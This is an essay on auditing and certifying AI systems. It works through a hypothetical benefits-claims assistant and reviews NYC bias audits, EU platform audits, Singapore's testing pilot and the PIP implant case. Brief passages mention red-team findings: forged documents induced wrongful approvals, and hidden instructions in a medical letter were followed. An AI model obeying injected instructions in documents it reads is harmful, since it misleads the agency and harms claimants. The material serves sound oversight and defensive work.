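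Published incident reports should include the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the affected people learned of it. Some OpenAI reports already include the first two. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes one incident that OpenAI discovered after 22 days and another that it discovered after ten.

These delays are useful, but they can make a careless company look better than it is, because the average leaves out incidents that nobody has found. A better test is for the auditor to stage a harmless incident without warning, such as a lookup of an invented neighbour's file, and time how long the vendor takes to report it.

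### How long to keep which records

There is a strong case for keeping logs of public benefits decisions longer than six months. A claimant may learn only after eight months that a refusal was wrong, and an auditor who comes once a year would find half the year's records deleted. But the logs contain payslips and medical letters, and the longer they are kept, the more people a single leak could harm. Detailed records of caseworkers' clicks can also end up being used to monitor staff.

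The agency can set different retention periods for different parts of the log. It could keep the full text of drafts and the figures the assistant read until the deadline for appeals has passed and the yearly audit is complete. After that, it could delete the personal details and keep the times, versions, outcomes and fingerprints for several more years. It would not delete records involved in an appeal or a suspected incident. The documents can stay in the claim file, where the agency already protects them, so the log needs only their fingerprints. The log can list caseworkers by number, and someone other than their manager can hold the key linking numbers to names.

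Deleting personal details would break a chain that contained them directly. The software should therefore store them separately and put only their fingerprint in the chain. A fingerprint can still reveal short details such as a date of birth, because anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible date until one matched. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to the details before it calculates the fingerprint, and destroys that number when it deletes the details.

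Logging also costs money, and the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns that it can slow a system down. For the benefits assistant, though, storage is a small part of the cost. If each of the 120,000 monthly model calls produced 200 kilobytes of text, a month of logs would take up 24 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Having people read the logs costs much more, because 598 sessions at ten minutes each take about 100 hours. A vendor that wants to save money should therefore keep full logs, have software check all of them, and have people read fewer. If it keeps details only for sessions that end in an error, it will lose the details of successful attacks, which usually look like ordinary approvals.

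Vendors may object that the logs reveal trade secrets, such as their instructions to the model. This justifies controlling who sees the logs, but not leaving the instructions out. The everyday log can contain the fingerprint of the instructions, and the auditor can read the full text in a secure room at the vendor's office. The public needs much less detail. Anthropic, for example, did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An auditor should see those names, because it needs them to request the organisations' own records and compare those with the logs.

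## Issuing the report or certificate and keeping it valid

At the end of the audit, the benefits assistant's auditor has test scores, a red-team record and the results of the log review. To reach a conclusion, the auditor compares this evidence with each requirement, then records and grades every deviation.

### From findings to a conclusion

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, uses two grades. A deviation is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor deviations from the same requirement can add up to a major one, because together they suggest a systematic fault. The same grades work for a product like the assistant, with a third category for warnings:

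| Grade | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Wrongful refusals exceed the limit, or a critical or high red-team failure is still open | Blocks a pass until the vendor repairs the fault and the auditor retests |
| Minor | The vendor reviewed two of 30 suspicious log entries a day late | Does not block a pass, but the vendor must agree a plan and a deadline |
| Observation | Wrongful refusals are within the limit but have risen in three successive audits | None, but the report mentions it |

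The auditor should settle the grading rules before seeing any results, because a vendor with a launch date will argue that major deviations are minor. The vendor should still be able to correct factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose allowing this at set points in the audit and recording the vendor's objections and the auditor's replies.

After a repair, the auditor should retest with new claims and rerun every altered form of the file, since a fix for one form can break another. The number of retests also needs a limit, because an assistant with a true rate of 3.5% has a slightly better than even chance of scoring 3% or less at least once in three attempts. One retest seems fair. If the assistant fails again, the vendor should have to explain the cause before submitting a new version.

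### A refused, a qualified and a clean conclusion

The red team left one high failure open in version 4.2, so the auditor would refuse a pass:

> The assistant (version 4.2, March 2027) does not meet the requirements. After a repair, false documents still led it to recommend approval of ineligible claims in 15 of 1,000 attempts. Wrongful refusals were within the limit, at 3.0%, but this does not offset the security failure. This is a reasonable-assurance conclusion.

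The next version fixes that problem, but its log has a gap:

> The auditor gives reasonable assurance that, as of July 2027, version 4.3 of the assistant meets the requirements, except those on logging. The log is missing 1,200 of the 120,000 model calls made in May, and the vendor has not explained why. The auditor gives no opinion on the error rate in live use.

By autumn the vendor has repaired the logging software:

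> Version 4.4 of the assistant (October 2027) meets the requirements in all material respects. In a test of 1,000 claims, the wrongful refusal rate was 2.6% for the original files and at most 3.4% for any altered form. No critical or high-severity red-team failure is open, and one minor finding is due for repair by December. This conclusion provides reasonable assurance and covers only this version, one benefit, and claims from employees.

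A certifier must either issue a certificate or refuse it, so the July conclusion is difficult to apply. The certifier could limit the certificate to accuracy and security and print the logging exception on the front page. But if the law or the agency's contract makes logging a condition of use, it should refuse the certificate.

Financial auditors can also issue a "disclaimer of opinion" when they cannot get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The assistant's auditor might need to issue one if the vendor withheld the logs altogether. Readers can easily mistake a disclaimer for a mild result, so the report has to give the reason for it. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access.

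### What to publish and what to redact

Illinois prescribes what its audit reports must contain, and California does the same for registered auditors. According to Mondaq, a report under California's AB 1405 must include the audit's scope, results and limits, supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies, and a signed compliance statement. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety standards.

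Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators. Other staff and public bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The public would get a summary, which the company may write, and a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Without that statement, a vendor could summarise the July conclusion as "independent audit completed".

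The auditor can reasonably withhold claimants' data, unused test claims, trade secrets and the successful attacks from the public version. That version should always include the conclusion, the level of assurance, and the evaluation and red-team results. If the assistant is already in use, the auditor should publish a refusal to certify at once, because the agency and claimants need to know, but the details of any attack that hasn't been fixed can stay secret.

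### How long a certificate lasts

Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend it only after a reassessment, and each extension has the same limit (European Commission, *Article 44*). Any supplement to a certificate lapses when the certificate does.

Four years is a long time for a certificate to remain valid when the software changes every month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The notified body therefore has to catch most problems through its periodic audits and the provider's mandatory reports of changes, with the expiry date as a backstop.

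The benefits assistant has neither, because its vendor assesses itself under Annex VI. The vendor's declaration has no expiry date, and the Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, companies do not have to repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect.

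Anyone who makes such a change becomes the provider. The agency could become responsible for the conformity assessment if it rebuilt the assistant without the vendor to handle another benefit.

The word "affect" in the definition is hard to apply, because almost any update affects accuracy a little, and a literal reading might include improvements. Schnurr proposes asking whether a change adds functions that bring new risks, or significantly alters performance, bias or robustness. He wants the rule to exclude routine updates so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. His paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading. But his argument has merit, because a vendor that needed a full reassessment for every repair might leave faults unrepaired. When he wrote, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidance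 on which changes the rule should cover.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the initial assessment and the technical documentation. Providers of other systems have a similar option under the words "foresee or plan" in Article 3(23).

Schnurr notes that this makes the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. Under Annex VI, the vendor writes the plan and nobody else approves it, so a vague entry such as "future model upgrades" could cover almost any change. A plan should count only if it names the change and the limits the changed system must meet.

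### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer make changes set out in an authorised "predetermined change control plan" without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for a device containing AI have three parts:

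1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making and testing it, covering the data, any retraining, the performance tests and the way users will learn of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance. If a changed device fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not release the change. The FDA allows another test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

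In one of the guidance's examples, software raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects instability as reliably as before. If the retrained model could also predict instability before it began, the manufacturer would need a new application to offer that feature, because the plan does not include it.

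The FDA also expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose each monthly update to the benefits assistant raises its rate of wrongful refusals by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 1.7%. A test of 1,000 claims would be too small to reveal the rise from one month to the next. After a year the rate would be 2.9%, still within the limit but about 70% higher than at the start. Schnurr suggests a similar safeguard for the EU, a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

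The American system is stricter in the most important respect, because someone other than the manufacturer approves the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA also wants the plan limited to a small number of specific changes. Still, the FDA does not check each update before release, so a manufacturer that tests carelessly could violate the plan without anyone noticing. The benefits agency could copy this approach by having its auditor approve the vendor's plan and rerun the tests for some updates.

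### Five changes to the benefits assistant

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor adopts a new version of the language model | Reassess fully | Every payslip reading and every draft depends on the model |
| The vendor edits its instructions to the model | Rerun selected tests | A small edit can change how the assistant treats a missing document |
| The vendor adds a tool that searches tenancy records | Repeat the red-team exercise and rerun selected accuracy tests | Attackers gain a new route to other people's data |
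| The agency admits self-employed claimants | Test a new sample from that group | They send invoices instead of payslips |
| The model's supplier updates it without notice | Stop using the drafts or restore the old version, then reassess fully | Nobody has tested what the agency is using |

A full reassessment covers the assistant's behaviour, including accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack. The auditor does not need to re-examine the vendor's staff training or log storage if neither has changed. An approved plan could cover a new model version, and the change would then not be a substantial modification. The vendor should run the same tests either way, but with a plan it knows the pass criteria in advance and can release the update as soon as the assistant meets them.

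How the certifier should respond to an edited instruction depends on the edit. The vendor already reruns the retired claims before every update. If the vendor has only corrected the agency's phone number and the results stay the same, the certifier doesn't need to do anything. An instruction to treat missing payslips as suspicious needs a test on new claims with missing payslips, even if the average score hasn't changed.

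A new group of claimants is the easiest change to overlook, because the software stays the same. Suppose self-employed people make up 2% of claims and the assistant wrongly refuses 20% of them, against 2.5% of the rest. The overall rate is 2.85%, which is within the 3% limit. The new group therefore needs its own sample and limit. Schnurr considers it unclear whether widening a system's use within one Annex III category is a substantial modification. Whatever the legal answer, the October certificate covers only employees, so using the assistant for self-employed people would be outside its scope.

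The supplier's unannounced update is the most worrying change, because the vendor may not know about it. Schnurr finds little in the Act on how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about changes. The vendor's contract with the supplier should therefore fix the model version and require notice of any replacement. Where the supplier's hardware can prove which model is running, the agency's computers can reject a model that doesn't match.

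Otherwise, the agency can run the same 200 retired claims every night. If random variation alone changes the recommendation on 1% of them, and the agency investigates when at least seven change, it would get a false alarm once or twice a year. An update that changed 5% of recommendations would set off the alarm on the first night nearly nine times in ten. The vendor may have seen these claims, but that hardly matters because they are used to detect changes, not to measure accuracy.

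### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to visit at least once a year between full audits, which are held every three years. At each visit to the assistant's vendor, the auditor should confirm that earlier repairs still work, compare the list of updates with the logs, and test one procedure without warning.

Some events should bring the auditor back sooner:

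- the assistant discloses another person's data
- errors in a sample of live decisions exceed the limit
- someone publishes an attack that works on the assistant
- the nightly claims reveal an unexplained change
- the vendor misses a deadline for a repair or an incident report

Brundage and colleagues would have certification lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when a condition it depends on no longer holds. Auditors then wouldn't have to rely on their own judgement to suspend a paying client. But an automatic rule could also penalize harmless changes, so marking the certificate "under review" is a better first step than withdrawing it, except after a serious failure.

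Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the Act's requirements must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem. The provider can avoid this by fixing the problem by a deadline the notified body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. A month might be a reasonable deadline for fixing incomplete records. For a leak of medical files, the deadline should be hours, or the body should suspend the certificate at once and let the provider appeal afterwards.

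A notified body's own failings can also cast doubt on the certificates it has issued. If a member state restricts, suspends or withdraws a body's designation, Article 36 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the national authority to assess the effect on that body's certificates. The authority must report its findings within three months and order the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

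Because suspending a private certificate does not switch the assistant off, the agency's contract should require caseworkers to decide claims without the assistant until the certifier lifts the suspension. If the fault began with an update on 12 July and the certifier suspended the certificate on 3 August, the agency should also use the version numbers in the log to find and reopen the refusals made between those dates.

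### Using one audit under several laws

A vendor that sells in Europe and California may want to pay for only one audit. California's SB 813 lets an IVO draw on audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, once it has identified what those audits leave out. Besides ISO/IEC 42001, Mondaq names SOC 2, a common audit of a company's security controls, as a possible source.

Evidence is easier to reuse than conclusions. If the red team found that the assistant follows hidden instructions in a medical letter, that finding is as relevant in California as in Europe. But the IVO would have to measure the 2.6% rate of wrongful refusals again on Californian claims, because a Californian agency has different forms, claimants and benefit rules.

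Before relying on an earlier report, the second auditor should check that it covers the same version and offers at least the same level of assurance. The first auditor must also meet the second law's rules on independence and hand over the working papers, because the second auditor can't verify the findings from a summary. Reuse saves money and spares the vendor's engineers from answering the same questions twice. However, mistakes in the first audit can carry over into the second, so the second auditor should rerun a small part of the tests.

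### Is a periodic certificate out of date on issue?

One objection to periodic certification is that a vendor with monthly updates may replace version 4.4 before the certifier signs the certificate. The October conclusion would still be true of version 4.4, but the agency would be using a newer version. The obvious remedy is to check continuously.

One objection to continuous checks is that they cost more. If two caseworkers each spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 claims, one full test takes 1,000 hours. Running it monthly would occupy about seven caseworkers full time. Automated checks are far cheaper, but they can only repeat old questions or look for known patterns. Checking a monthly sample of 50 live decisions in the same way as the full test would take 600 hours a year and would include new kinds of claim.

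Continuous checking can also weaken the auditor's independence. An auditor who talks to the vendor's engineers every day may begin to suggest repairs, and will then be judging their own advice. The agency can reduce this risk by running the nightly claims itself and sending every alarm to the auditor and the vendor at the same time. The auditor would set the alarm levels but leave the repairs to the vendor.

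The critics are right about a certificate that shows only a date. A public register could instead list the certified version, the version in use, the date of the last check, and whether the certificate is current, under review or suspended. The yearly audit would still be necessary, because the 200 old claims cannot include kinds of forgery invented later.

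## How existing audit and certification regimes have performed

The audits in Illinois and the EU's assessments of high-risk AI have not begun, so nobody can yet say how well they work. Other regimes have results. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's largest online platforms have published two full rounds of yearly audits. Singapore has paired companies that use generative AI with outside testers. An older scandal over breast implants shows that a manufacturer with an approved quality system can still sell a dangerous product.

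### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure.

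Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated such limits for published audits in *Auditing the Audits*. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share would be 28%.

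#### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job-seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides whether its own use of a tool meets the definition, and outsiders cannot check. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or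 was never covered by it.

New York City's original proposal would have covered most AI hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Researcher Jacob Metcalf said the final version gave employers "almost unlimited discretion".

New York City could have required employers that considered themselves exempt to register and document their reasons, as the EU's AI Act requires of providers. The city could then have challenged doubtful claims. Without such a requirement, nobody knew how many audits to expect, so the weakness was visible before the first audit appeared.

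#### What the audits contained

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In interviews for a companion study, audit firm employees said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Some had clients that paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue them for discrimination. Published results that are much better than what auditors see in private are an early sign of selective publication.

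Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies' findings differ less than they seem to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single one below 0.8 places it in the 53%.

The audits also had basic faults. Most (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit on one company's website may include few or none of that company's applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Applicants can learn nothing about the tool from random scores. Readers can spot this by checking where the data came from, although 9% of the reports did not make that clear.

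#### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. By September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the main figures. 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the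 same audits.

The test calls in New York State's audit of Local Law 144 enforcement are cheap, and any regulator could copy them in the first month of a new law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, still expect stronger enforcement.

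#### Did employers change anything?

A lawyer said that some employers had stopped using AI in hiring after New York's law took effect, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, told Columbia News Service that many clients contacted it with concerns after the law took effect. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the software. The lawyer's clients feared a return to alumni networks and word of mouth, which may well be worse for women and minorities, but nobody has measured this.

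The law also gave researchers figures they would not otherwise have had. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully, which fits the small number of published audits.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Article 37 requires each platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets its duties under the act. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics had often questioned the platforms' own data and called for outside verification.

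For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, negative, or "positive with comments", meaning the platform complies but could do better. The auditor needs at least reasonable assurance to give a positive conclusion. This is more demanding than New York's law, which only requires auditors to report ratios.

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. Many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

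The auditors did find fault with their clients. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All duties together | 11% | 6% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Explaining recommender systems and offering one without profiling | 13–25% | 0% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved organisations | 0% | 23% |
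| Telling people promptly about decisions on content they reported, and how to appeal | 15% | 43% |

A further 17% of conclusions in 2024 and 15% in 2025 were positive with comments. In 2025, 19 of the 23 audited platforms received a negative overall opinion, because a few failures can outweigh many positive conclusions.

#### Duties without a conclusion

The overall percentages exclude duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. In 2024, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company's compliance with them. An industry group that includes all three large firms had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, arguing that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen.

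Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip duties the Commission is investigating. Auditors have reason to be cautious, since one that clears a platform shortly before the Commission fines it could face a lawsuit. But skipping these duties deprives the public of an outside check where there is most reason to want one. An auditor could avoid much of the risk by publishing its tests and their results, even without a conclusion. A regulator can spot the problem early by listing the duties under investigation and checking how many have a conclusion.

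#### Criteria that the platform defines

Many terms in the DSA, such as "timely", need interpretation. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the legal text as its criterion and added Facebook's own definition if there was one. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case where EY explained why a definition was inadequate.

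This is the same weakness as in ISO/IEC 42001 and the Illinois act, although here the law did not intend it. EY and Meta, Facebook's owner, had agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, so a regulator that read the contract first would have known what the audit could not find.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a duty concerning influencers' advertising and found that all had passed, even though their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigour. FTI did better when it checked whether X's terms were written in plain language, because it ran readability tests and published the benchmark.

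#### Recommender algorithms

EY's report on YouTube says that EY gives no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

The zero in the table for 2025 is therefore easy to misread, because those duties cover only what platforms tell users about their recommender systems and whether users can choose one without profiling. For YouTube, EY compared the code and documentation with the public description and found that the main parameters matched. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the system promotes harmful videos. Even on the narrower duties, EY did not mention a problem campaigners had reported on Facebook and Instagram, where a user's choice to switch off profiling did not last.

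*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct method, in which auditors sample posts and assess them against the law and the platform's rules. Samples taken before moderation show what people upload, and samples taken after it show what users see. The EU's audit rules already mention sampling and require auditors to justify their sample sizes. The proposed method resembles having caseworkers redo a sample of the benefits assistant's live decisions, and it would give a regulator an error rate instead of a description of a process.

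#### X replaces its auditor

FTI, X's auditor, was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. It did so even though the Commission was already investigating X. In one case, X said that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but did not produce it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round it hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, asks whether platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor.

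X received a less critical report on those duties after changing auditors, and a law that lets the client choose its auditor makes this easy. The sequence does not prove X's motive, since AliExpress also changed auditors and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically. A regulator should treat a change of auditor straight after a negative report as a warning, and ask both the platform and the departing auditor to explain it.

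On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. It had opened the investigation in 2023, before the first audit, so the fine does not show that the audits led to enforcement. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the DSA and concluded three.

#### The case for the platform audits

Defenders of the audits can point to faults that companies fixed. The second audit report on Google Play (Google, 2025) has a separate grade for faults that the company fixed during the audit period or in response to the previous audit. Other platforms added contact points and more languages partway through the audit year. The reports also revealed internal definitions, such as Facebook's 72 hours, which critics can now dispute.

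The fall in negative conclusions is harder to interpret because it may reflect better compliance, more lenient auditors or the addition of four platforms in the second round. KPMG is a DSA auditor and has an interest in showing that the audits work. Without independent repeat measurements like those in the Gujarat experiment, nobody can tell how much of the fall reflects better compliance.

### Singapore's testing pilot

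Singapore tried out AI testing before making any of it compulsory. In February 2025, a government agency and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a bank's internal chatbot, and tools for investigating money laundering and summarising medical reports.

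The testers examined whole applications because most earlier work had focused on the models inside them. Applications proved harder to test than models for two reasons. The acceptable error rate depends on the use, and is lower for a medical tool than for a customer-service chatbot. An application also connects the model to existing data and software, which gives it more places to fail. If a medical summary is wrong, the model may have misread the report, or the software may have given it the wrong patient's file.

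Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage of this testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This supports having experienced caseworkers decide every test claim again, which is the expensive part of the robustness clause for the benefits assistant.

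The pilot led to a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit covers four risks: made-up statements, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and attacks. A vendor of benefits software would also need to test for wrong decisions, since an assistant can read every payslip correctly and still apply the wrong income limit.

The pilot's main success was giving testers access to applications already in use, with the cooperation of the organisations that ran them. But these organisations had chosen to take part, so the pilot can't show how a reluctant vendor would behave. If Singapore ever makes testing compulsory, an early sign of reluctance would be companies offering testers a demonstration copy instead of the product their customers use.

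### The breast implants of Poly Implant Prothèse

In 2010 the French authorities found that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system for EU certification (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017).

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed and sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, after PIP had become insolvent. She argued that TÜV Rheinland could have detected the fraud if it had properly reviewed PIP's business records, visited unannounced and tested the implants.

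In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the medical-device law of the time did not generally require a notified body to do any of these things, but that the body had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court considered the notified body's role to be meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

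National courts had already disagreed about liability. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. Up to that point, every German court that dealt with the implants had rejected liability.

The failure here was in the criteria, which allowed a certifier to approve a quality system without testing the factory's products. A duty to react to warning signs protects patients poorly when routine inspections are unlikely to reveal any. The certifier still has a reasonable defence, since a company that sets out to deceive inspectors will sometimes succeed, and few certifiers would assess risky products if they had to pay for every fraud.

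An outsider could have noticed this weakness before the fraud came to light by asking whether any of the certifier's evidence came from a source PIP did not control. For instance, an inspector could have compared the amount of medical silicone suppliers sold to PIP with the number of implants PIP made. This is the same kind of check as comparing the benefits assistant's log with the model developer's bill.

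A software vendor could deceive an assessor in the same way. Since no notified body checks the benefits assistant, the agency would have to require surprise tests of the live version in its purchasing contract.
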